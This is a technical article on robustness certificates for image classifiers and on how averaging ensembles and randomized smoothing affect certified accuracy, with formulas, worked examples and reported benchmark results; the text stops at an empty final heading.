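# Ensembles and selection architectures for certified accuracy

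## What a robustness certificate says and what it costs in accuracy

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction at one input stays the same for every perturbation of that input up to a stated size. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would not notice, but enough that a neural network classifies them differently. Networks trained for certified robustness usually misclassify more unperturbed inputs than networks trained for accuracy alone. Ensembles and selection architectures combine several models to try to reduce this loss of accuracy. Judging such a system requires knowing how its designers derived the combined certificate, whether the derivation is valid, and how much accuracy the combination recovers.

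### Robustness at a single input

A classifier takes an input x, usually an image written as a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score (the argmax). A margin is the gap between the top score and another class's score.

A distance and a size ε define what counts as a small change. The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Most work uses either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel can change by up to ε at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the scale of ℓ2 changes with the example that an ε of 1.0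 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Common ℓ∞ values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, which allow every pixel to change by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels.

A classifier is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball of radius ε around x. This definition does not mention the correct label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that a model that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid certificate there, which guarantees only that the model gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may resist every known perturbation even though nobody can prove that it is robust. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a closed formula,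 but that distance may be tiny.

A certifier is a procedure that, for a given input, either certifies local robustness or declines. It is sound if, whenever it certifies an input, no perturbation of size at most ε changes the prediction. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a certifier is therefore unsound if it certifies x and a neighbour x′ within distance ε has a different prediction, even if x′ is not certified. This matters a good deal when several models share a system.

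A sound certifier can fail to certify some robust inputs. An exact method would certify all of them, but the exact problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and the computation required grows quickly with network size. Practical certifiers are therefore often conservative, so an input they fail to certify may still be robust.

Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. An attack searches the ball for a perturbation that changes the prediction, but it may miss one that exists. Adversarial training has the same weakness because it trains a network on the perturbations that such a search finds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is always at least as high as certified accuracy.

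Accuracy under attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained a published network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. Its accuracy under attack was 68.76%, but a fast, conservative certifier could prove robustness for only 50.09% of the test images. For roughly 19% of the images, the attack failed but the certifier could not prove robustness. A slower, complete verifier closes part of such a gap. On the originally published network, it raised the certified share from 51.35% to 63.24%.

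### Deterministic certificates

Some certifiers bound the outputs that a network can produce over the whole perturbation ball. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit, so the bounds for each layer form a box. The ℓ∞ ball around an input x is itself a box, with centre x and half-width ε in each coordinate. A linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b maps a box with centre c and half-width r into a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and its two inputs can each vary by 0.1, its output can vary by at most 0.3. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to each end of the interval. At the last layer, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's margin over each other class. If all these bounds are positive,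 no point in the ball can change the prediction.

The bounds are sound, but they can be very loose. If two units both equal the same input, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of ±2ε. Such errors accumulate over the layers. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) penalised the network during training for its worst case under the interval bounds, mixed with the ordinary loss, and the network adapted until the bounds were tight. Methods built on this idea still give the best results in their class. In the tuning study by Kaulen and colleagues, the best-known mixtures reach about 82% clean and 64% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only about 55% and 34% at 8/255. These figures are somewhat flattering because Kaulen and colleagues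 followed common practice and tuned their settings on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training data instead, the results at 2/255 were worse throughout.

The other deterministic route needs only one number about the network. A score function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never moves the vector of scores by more than L·t. Now take the margin M between the top class and the runner-up. The shortest way to close that gap is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which is a move of length M/√2. The input must therefore travel at least

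R = M / (√2 · L)

in ℓ2 distance before the prediction can change. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. The computation costs a single pass through the network.

L is hard to determine and hard to keep small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinarily trained network the product is usually so large that the radius is useless. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, for instance with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and train them for large margins. These networks still lose accuracy when trained for a larger radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained the same two-billion-parameter design twice on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The version trained for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and certified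 41.2%. The version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f, without analyzing the inside of the network. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs f on the results. The prediction g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return for a noisy copy. The certificate applies only to g, and f may be as fragile as before.

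Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee now in general use. Suppose f returns the top class on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g keeps its prediction for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

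The proof works by finding the worst-case base classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top class probability p on the original cloud, the one whose top-class probability falls most under this shift is linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its top-class probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) holds for all of them. In a two-class problem, no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

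With more than two classes, a slightly better formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The usual shortcut sets q = 1 − p, which gives the simpler R = σΦ⁻¹(p). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the shortcut never gives a larger radius than the full formula, which can also certify some inputs for which p is below one half.

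Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set (100,000) and count how often f returns the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α. The tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for an unknown proportion.
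4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the lower bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

Because CERTIFY relies on sampling, it has a failure probability α. At the usual value of 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance per input that it returns a radius within which g is not constant. Sampling also reduces the certified radius, because the radius is computed from a lower bound on p. The reduction is small in the worked example, where about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 are enough for a lower bound of 0.9. It is larger when p is very close to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays just short of 1, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The procedure is also slow, taking Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture.

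### Measuring accuracy and robustness together

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a system classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it classifies correctly and certifies with a radius of at least r. In smoothing papers, certified accuracy at radius zero usually serves as clean accuracy, so abstentions count as errors.

Many smoothing papers also report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with zeros for misclassified and uncertified inputs. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough samples. This is possible because the radius grows steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much radius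 as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They also found that the training methods with the best ACR did worse on hard inputs than plain training on noisy images. A gain in ACR alone is weak evidence that a system protects more inputs, and certified accuracy at several radii is a better guide.

### Why one model cannot have everything

In randomized smoothing, σ controls the trade-off between certified radius and accuracy. For a fixed p, the radius is proportional to σ, so large radii need strong noise. Strong noise also obscures the image, which lowers p. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports this effect for a strong CIFAR-10 system that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. The system's clean accuracy was 86.6% at σ = 0.25 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0. However, it cannot certify any input at radius 1 with σ = 0.25, because the largest radius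 it can certify with the 10,000 samples used is about 3.2σ, or 0.8.

The best noise level σ also differs from input to input, so any single σ is wrong for many inputs. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains this geometrically. When a class occupies a narrow region of the input space, adding noise first enlarges the certified radius, then shrinks it, and finally removes it as the class's region under the smoothed classifier vanishes.

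It is less clear how much of the loss is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an informal theorem that, for some data distributions, an ordinary classifier can be highly accurate by adding up many weak clues, while every robust classifier has to ignore those clues and accept lower accuracy. This shows that such distributions exist, but not that photographs are among them. Network design does not seem to explain all of the loss, since *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture.

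Part of the reported accuracy loss comes from weak baselines. Kaulen and colleagues retuned one older method at radius 2/255, raising its clean accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3% and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised both accuracies by widening the network. A combined system should therefore be compared with a well-tuned single model that uses similar compute, because beating a small or badly tuned one shows little.

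There are four main ways to combine models. The first is to average their outputs. The average is itself a set of scores, so a certifier can treat the whole ensemble as one large network. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses such an average as the base classifier for smoothing. The second is to combine the models' finished predictions and certificates by a fixed rule, such as a vote, or a cascade that returns the prediction of the first model able to certify the input. The third is a routed system, which uses a router to select the model for each input. A perturbation that changes the router's choice can change the prediction even when every model's own prediction stays the same. The fourth is blending, which mixes the scores of a robust classifier with those of a more accurate one at every input. A certificate for the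 mixture must hold for whatever scores the accurate classifier might produce inside the ball.

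## Averaging the outputs of certified networks

The simplest combined system averages the scores of several networks. Take members f₁ to f_N and non-negative weights α₁ to α_N that sum to 1. The ensemble computes

g(x) = α₁f₁(x) + … + α_N f_N(x)

and predicts the class with the highest average score. One linear layer on top of the members computes this average, so any sound certifier that can handle the resulting network certifies the ensemble. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, did this with an existing certifier. They rewrote the members' convolutional layers as fully connected ones and merged them into larger layers, after which the certifier needed no changes.

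### Adding the members' bounds

A certifier can also bound each member separately and take the weighted sum of the bounds. Suppose interval bounds show that member t's margin between the ensemble's top class and some other class is at least m_t throughout the perturbation ball. The ensemble's margin is then at least α₁m₁ + … + α_N m_N. If this sum is positive for every other class, the ensemble's prediction cannot change. Some of the m_t may be negative, since larger margins from other members can offset them. A majority vote over the members' certificates does not allow this offsetting, because it counts only whether each member has a certificate.

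The sum is pessimistic, however, because often no single perturbation brings every member to its lowest margin.

Linear bounds lose less. For each member, an algorithm such as CROWN computes a linear function of the perturbation δ that stays below the member's margin throughout the ball:

margin of member t at x + δ ≥ a_t · δ + b_t.

Here a_t is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and b_t is a constant. A weighted sum of such functions is again linear and lies below the ensemble's margin. Its lowest value over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is

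M = Σ α_t b_t − ε ‖Σ α_t a_t‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The slopes are summed before the absolute values come in, so slopes of opposite sign cancel.

A two-pixel example shows how slopes can cancel. Suppose the two members have slopes (2, −1) and (−1, 2), both constants are 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Each member's own bound is 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, so neither is certified. With equal weights, the average slopes are (0.5, 0.5) and the ensemble's bound is 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the ensemble is certified. The ensemble's bound is never worse than the weighted average of the members' separate bounds, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms.

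The Lipschitz route is simpler. If the members' constants are L₁ to L_N, the average has a constant of at most Σ α_t L_t, so an average of networks with constant 1 also has constant 1 or less. The usual formula then gives a radius from the ensemble's margin. Brau and colleagues state that formula for every ℓp distance, and for ℓ∞ the divisor is 2L instead of √2 · L. Because a Lipschitz constant contains no information about direction, this bound does not tighten when the members' slopes oppose each other.

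### Choosing the weights

With the default of equal weights, a fragile member can weaken the average. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) proposed RobBoost, an algorithm that chooses the weights to make the bound M large.

The members' scores first need a common scale. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its margin bound by ten and leaves its robustness unchanged. What matters is the size of the constant b_t relative to the slopes a_t. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each member's scores by Z_t, the average of b_t over all training examples and all wrong classes. The normalized bound for the ensemble is

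M = Σ α_t b_t/Z_t − ε ‖Σ α_t a_t/Z_t‖₁.

RobBoost then minimizes the sum of max(0, 1 − M) over all training examples and wrong classes. This penalty is zero when the bound M is at least 1 and grows linearly as M falls below 1. It replaces the number of uncertified cases, which is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps.

The algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and rescales the others so that the total stays at 1. The loss is piecewise linear in that weight, so its minimum lies at a kink or at one of the ends, 0 or 1. RobBoost sorts the kinks and evaluates the loss at each. This procedure does not always find the best weights, but Zhang and colleagues found two or three passes sufficient. The members do not change, so RobBoost needs to compute their bounds only once. In the experiments, computing the bounds and optimizing the weights took one to two hours, while training each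 member took hours or days.

To save time, they left out the training examples that every member certifies, since the average certifies those anyway. They also left out the examples that no member certifies, assuming that an ensemble cannot help there, although the two-pixel case shows that it can. Leaving these out affects only the choice of weights, not the validity of the certificates. It removed at most 2.84% of examples on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and 14.11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

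The main experiment used 12 small networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, with varied architectures and certified training. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified, equal weights | Certified, RobBoost | Clean, equal weights | Clean, RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.3% | 87.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
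| MNIST, 0.3 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.3% | 50.5% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.5% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 39.1% |

Certified accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. The clean accuracies seem less reliable, because the underlying error rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they were measured on only 256 test images. If so, the largest clean gain, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, means nine more images were classified correctly.

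These figures compare two ways of weighting an ensemble and do not show whether an ensemble beats its best member. Zhang and colleagues tested that in a smaller experiment with five networks of one architecture, each trained on a random 80% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the five networks certified between 44.9% and 45.3% of test images, and the average of their outputs certified 46.4%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 58.2% for the best member to 59.2%. On MNIST at 0.3, the members varied more, certifying between 48.4% and 57.0%. The plain average certified 56.1% and the optimized average 57.2%. The ensemble therefore gained about one point over its best member on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.2 points on MNIST, using five times the computation.

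Training the members to complement each other helps more. In a variant modelled on gradient boosting, Zhang and colleagues trained the networks one after another, freezing the earlier ones and training each new one to raise the bound of the ensemble so far. Certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 rose from 60.2% to 65.4%, with most of the gain coming from the first two or three networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it rose only from 48.8% to 50.5%.

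Jonas and Evans trained each member of an ensemble to resist perturbations only for images of certain digits, then averaged the members' outputs. On MNIST at 0.1, a single network trained for all digits certified 72.7% of test images. Two specialists together certified up to 78.1%, five certified 85.3% and ten certified 85.6%, while clean error fell from 5.0% to 1.5%. One of the ten specialists certified only 8.5% on its own. The gain depended on the kind of specialization, since an ensemble of two members trained instead to prevent predictions from changing towards certain digits certified only 35.6%. Jonas and Evans did not test an average of ten ordinary networks or a single network of ten times the size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from specialization.

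Both sets of experiments started from weak networks. Zhang and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 ensemble at 8/255 beat the best earlier network trained by the same method, which certified 21.8% and was four times the size of all their members together. Single networks have since reached much higher certified accuracy. The results collected in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* include 98.5% on MNIST at 0.1, 94.0% on MNIST at 0.3, 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. Tuning on the test set inflates such figures, at both 2/255 and 8/255 according to Kaulen and colleagues, but the gap between the older and newer networks is large. Neither set of experiments shows whether averaging would improve networks this strong.

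### A theory of the ensemble certificate

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, studied that question in general terms and reached a mostly negative answer. Their main tool refines the Lipschitz constant to take account of direction. They replace the constant by a set S of slope vectors. A function f is S-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and y,

−ρ_S(x − y) ≤ f(y) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(y − x),

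where ρ_S(δ) is the largest value of s · δ for any s in S. In words, ρ_S(δ) is the most that f can rise when the input moves by δ. For a differentiable function, S can be the set of all its gradients. If S is a ball of radius L in the appropriate norm, the definition reduces to the ordinary one.

A certificate follows as before. Let c be the classifier's top class at x, let i be another class, and let r_i be the margin between them. The difference f_i − f_c equals −r_i at x and has its own slope set S_i. A perturbation δ is safe if ρ_{S_i}(δ) ≤ r_i for every i. The certificate Q is the set of all such perturbations and need not be a ball. For example, in the one-dimensional classifier with scores x − 1 and 1 − x, the second class leads by 4 at x = −1. An ordinary Lipschitz certificate covers perturbations from −2 to 2, while Q also covers all perturbations below −2, because moving left only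 increases the lead. Petrov and colleagues prove that, for any norm, Q contains the region that the ordinary formula certifies.

Their Theorem 3 extends this to a weighted average of two classifiers. Let c now be the ensemble's top class, let r_i be the ensemble's margins, and let S¹_i and S²_i be the members' slope sets for the difference between class i and class c. The ensemble keeps its prediction for every δ with

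α₁ ρ_{S¹_i}(δ) + α₂ ρ_{S²_i}(δ) ≤ r_i for all i ≠ c.

Equivalently, the ensemble's slope set contains every sum of one vector from α₁S¹_i and one from α₂S²_i. Larger ensembles follow by repeating the step.

Comparing the ensemble's certificate Q_g with the members' certificates Q₁ and Q₂ gives three outcomes:

- **Uniform gain:** Q_g contains every perturbation that either member certifies, and more.
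- **In between:** Q_g contains everything that both members certify, and nothing that neither does.
- **Uniform loss:** Q_g leaves out some perturbations that both members certify, and adds none.

An in-between result can still be useful. If one member is robust mainly in some directions and the other in different ones, the average can have a certificate that is more even across directions than either member's.

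### What agreement between members allows

Members trained on the same data usually agree on the most likely class, and often on the runner-up too. Theorem 4 shows that such agreement rules out a uniform gain, provided that each member has one slope set that covers all its classes. If the members share a top class and a runner-up, the ensemble's margin between these two classes is the weighted average of theirs, α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, and its sensitivity in any direction is the weighted average of their sensitivities. Adding the members' inequalities then shows that a perturbation is safe for the ensemble if it is safe for both members, and unsafe if it is unsafe for both.

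When the members' slope sets are balls of radius ε₁ and ε₂, the ensemble's certified radius is

R = (α₁r₁ + α₂r₂) / (2(α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂)).

Suppose two members have margins of 1 and 0.75 and slope radii of 0.5 and 0.2 at some input. Their certified radii are then 1 and 1.875, and an equal-weight average has a radius of 1.25, which is smaller than the second member's alone.

A uniform gain requires some disagreement among the members. The clearest case is when all members and classes share the same slope, as when every member uses the same randomized smoothing noise, because the certificate then depends only on the margin over the runner-up. Suppose two members return the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4). They agree on the top class but have different runners-up, and each has a margin of 0.2. Their average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with a margin of 0.4, so the certified radius doubles.

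Proposition 3 limits how far this can go. Let r be the largest margin of any member and K the number of classes. A member's top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so its top score is at most (1 + r)/2. The same limit holds for the average. At least (1 − r)/2 of the total score is then left for the other K − 1 classes, and the largest of these gets at least an equal share. The ensemble's margin is therefore at most

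r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With 10 classes, if the best member's margin is 0.2, the ensemble's margin can be at most 0.556, so the certified radius could almost triple. If the best member's margin is 0.8, the limit is 0.889, and the radius could grow by 11%. With two classes the formula reduces to r, so there is no gain. An ensemble can reach the limit, but for 10 classes Petrov and colleagues' construction needs nine members that share a top class, each with a different runner-up and a score of zero on every other class.

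Random ensembles stay far below the limit. Petrov and colleagues drew 1,000 ensembles of two to four members with random scores over four classes. With equal weights, only a few had a larger margin than their best member, while 43.2% had a smaller margin than their worst member.

Those losses come from disagreement about the top class. If two members predict different classes, some choice of weights leaves the ensemble with no certificate (Proposition 4). As the weight shifts from one member to the other, the ensemble's prediction has to switch at some point, and two classes tie there. For example, members with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both confident, but their equal-weight average is (0.5, 0.5).

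This cannot happen when all members agree on the top class. The ensemble's top score is then the average of the members' top scores, and its runner-up's score is at most the average of theirs, so its margin cannot fall below the smallest member margin. It follows, by Propositions 5 and 6, that a uniform loss cannot occur, even if the members have different slope sets. However, averaging cannot improve accuracy at such an input, because the ensemble predicts the same class as every member. It can correct a mistake only where members disagree, and there the certificate may shrink to zero.

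This can still improve certified accuracy at small radii. A wrong answer doesn't count toward certified accuracy however large its certificate is, so replacing it with the right answer helps even if the new certificate is small.

Gains remain limited when members differ in smoothness. Proposition 7 covers two members that agree on the top class and have slope sets of the same shape but different sizes. In the simplest case, where each member is equally sensitive for every pair of classes, the certified radius can exceed the better member's by at most (1 − r)/m, where r is the smaller of the two margins and m the smaller slope radius. This limit goes to zero as both margins approach 1. Proposition 8 covers two members with different runner-ups when all remaining classes have low scores. For a uniform gain, each member has to be more robust against the other's runner-up than the other member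 is. Petrov and colleagues consider this unlikely without special training, and think it justifies earlier proposals to diversify the members' scores for classes other than the top one.

### Certificates of trained ensembles

To see which outcomes occur in practice, Petrov and colleagues separately smoothed networks that Horváth and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise, then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. Each ensemble had six members for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. All members of an ensemble used the same noise level σ, so comparing margins was enough to compare certificates.

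| Ensemble | Mean margin, ensemble | Mean margin, one member | Inputs where the ensemble beats that member | Inputs where it is below every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 35.5% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 43.7% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 47.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 43.2% | 10.2% |

In all four ensembles, averaging reduced the certificate for more than half the inputs, compared with using one member. The average reduction was small, at most 0.03 in margin. A uniform gain occurred at none of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 inputs and at 7 of the 500 ImageNet inputs.

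Averaging sometimes also removed almost all of the certified robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, six networks with margins of at least 0.09 were split between "horse" and "deer", and the ensemble's margin was 0.0069. On one ImageNet image, three networks gave three different wrong answers, and the ensemble's certificate was almost 30 times smaller than that of its least robust member. Petrov and colleagues remark that people would probably find these images confusing too, so a tiny certificate may be a sign of good calibration.

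This comparison includes the margins of wrong predictions, and those margins do not affect certified accuracy. The experiment therefore does not show that averaging lowers certified accuracy.

Petrov and colleagues also caution that the theory's results hold at one input at a time, and that the best member differs from input to input. An ensemble can therefore be slightly worse than the best member at every input and still be more robust overall than any fixed member. This may partly explain why the five CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues did better together than any one of them alone.

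They also caution that certificates based on slope sets may be loose. Theorem 3 combines every slope of one member with every slope of the other, even if the two never occur at the same input. For example, suppose two classifiers for two classes have margins of 0.5 + sin x and 0.5 − sin x. Each changes its prediction for some x, but their average has a margin of 0.5 everywhere, so its prediction never changes. Theorem 3 does not account for this cancellation, and at x = 0 it certifies the average only up to a distance of 0.5, the same as for each member. The linear bounds in RobBoost can account for some of it because they apply to one ball around one input. Propositions 3 and 7 therefore limit only what slope sets can certify, and an ensemble's true robustness may be greater.

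The Lipschitz formula is considerably loose for smoothed networks. With σ = 1, a top-class probability of 0.99 and a runner-up probability of 0.01, it gives a radius of about 0.61, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.33. The order of averaging and smoothing also matters. Horváth and colleagues average the scores before smoothing, so each noisy copy of the input counts as one vote for the ensemble's top class, and a small but steady lead in the average score can become a near-unanimous vote.

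## Ensembles inside randomized smoothing

The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, so it covers an ensemble that averages its members' scores and returns the top class without any change. Horváth and colleagues use the simplest version, in which k networks have equal weights:

f̄(x) = (f¹(x) + … + fᵏ(x)) / k.

They average the logits, which are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

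In the CERTIFY procedure, the ensemble casts one vote per noisy copy. With ten members and 100,000 copies, the procedure takes a million network evaluations but gives only 100,000 votes. The failure probability α stays the same because the procedure still estimates only one proportion.

All members have to receive the same noisy copy of the input. If each of the k members received its own independent noise, the base classifier's input would consist of k noisy images, and a perturbation δ would shift all of them. The combined shift would have length √k · ‖δ‖, so the certified radius for a given vote share would shrink by a factor of √k.

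### Averaging before or after smoothing

In a two-class problem, three networks might each return the correct class on 80% of noisy copies of an image, with independent errors. One way to combine them is to smooth each network separately and average the three vote shares. The average is 0.80, so at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.42, the same as for one network.

The other way is to let the networks vote on each noisy copy. The majority is correct whenever at least two networks are, which happens with probability

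0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

The radius rises to about 0.63. The average of the vote shares depends only on how often each network is wrong. A vote on each copy also benefits when the networks make mistakes on different copies, because the other two can outvote the mistaken one.

Giving each network its own noise to make the errors independent would divide the radius of 0.63 by √3, leaving 0.36, which is less than one network achieves alone.

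The gain depends heavily on the networks' errors being independent. If the three networks always fail on the same copies, the majority is correct on 80% of all copies and the radius stays at 0.42. If they behave identically on half the copies and independently on the rest, the majority is correct on 84.8% and the radius is about 0.51. Voting can even reduce the radius. If errors always come in pairs, so that two networks fail together on 30% of copies, the majority is correct on only 70% and the radius falls to 0.26.

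Voting also makes errors more frequent when the members are usually wrong. If each of three networks is correct on 40% of copies, with independent errors, the majority is correct on only 35.2%. The smoothed ensemble then returns the wrong class with a larger certificate than any member has.

This example helps to reconcile the gains from smoothed ensembles with the negative results of Petrov and colleagues. Their theory starts from the members' final scores and shows that, with two classes, an ensemble cannot have a larger margin than its best member. The example also has two classes, and its members agree on the top one, yet the radius grows by half. The two results are compatible because a smoothed ensemble that picks a class for each noisy copy of the input is not an average of its smoothed members.

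The order matters because the system picks a class for each copy. If it instead averaged the networks' output probabilities over all copies, both orders would give the same result. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) prove this in one line in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, using the fact that the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

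### The variance argument

Real networks trained on the same data make neither independent nor identical errors. Horváth and colleagues model the cases in between. For a fixed image x, they write each network's logits on a noisy copy as the sum of two random parts:

- **The clean component** is the network's output on the image without noise. It differs between networks because training starts from random weights and uses random noise.
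- **The noise component** is the change in the output caused by the noise. It averages to zero if the network is roughly linear near x.

Let class 1 be the top class. A noisy copy of the input counts as a vote for class 1 if class 1's margin over every other class is positive. The networks differ only in their random training seed, so they have the same expected margin, and averaging them does not change it.

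Averaging does reduce the variance. For either component, let s² be the variance of one network's margin, and let ζs² be the covariance between the margins of two networks. The correlation ζ lies between 0 and 1. The variance of an average of k margins contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

(k s² + k(k − 1) ζ s²) / k² = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The last factor is the ratio of the ensemble's variance to a single network's. It equals 1/k for uncorrelated networks and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. With ten members and ζ = 0.5, it is 0.55. As k grows, it approaches ζ, so adding members cannot remove the variance they share.

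After training, only the noise component changes from copy to copy, and reducing it keeps more copies from crossing the decision boundary. Averaging the clean components protects against a training run that happens to give a network an unusually small or negative margin at x.

A smaller variance raises the top class's vote share p when the expected margins are positive. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

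p ≥ 1 − Σ vᵢ / mᵢ²,

where mᵢ is the expected margin over class i, vᵢ is its total variance, and the sum runs over all other classes. The effect on the radius is easiest to see when only one other class matters and the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then p = Φ(m/s), and the smoothing formula reduces to R = σm/s. Cutting the variance to 0.55 of its former value multiplies this radius by 1/√0.55, or about 1.35. No number of members can multiply it by more than 1/√ζ.

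Horváth and colleagues checked the model on 50 small networks (ResNet20) for CIFAR-10. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and somewhat less well at σ = 1.0, where the networks are no longer close to linear over the range of the noise. In one fitted example, replacing a single network with 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Using the same computation to draw 50 times as many noisy copies for one network raised it by only 28%. Extra copies tighten the lower bound on p, while averaging raises p itself. The advantage of averaging is greatest for images near a decision boundary, and the number of copies matters more when p is already close to 1.

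The formula also predicts diminishing returns. An ensemble of k members achieves a fraction 1 − 1/k of the largest possible reduction in variance, so three members achieve 67% of it, five 80% and ten 90%. The measured results are similar. For ResNet20 networks trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius (ACR) was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for 50. Three members thus achieved 63% of the gain from 50, five 80% and ten 92%.

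### Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

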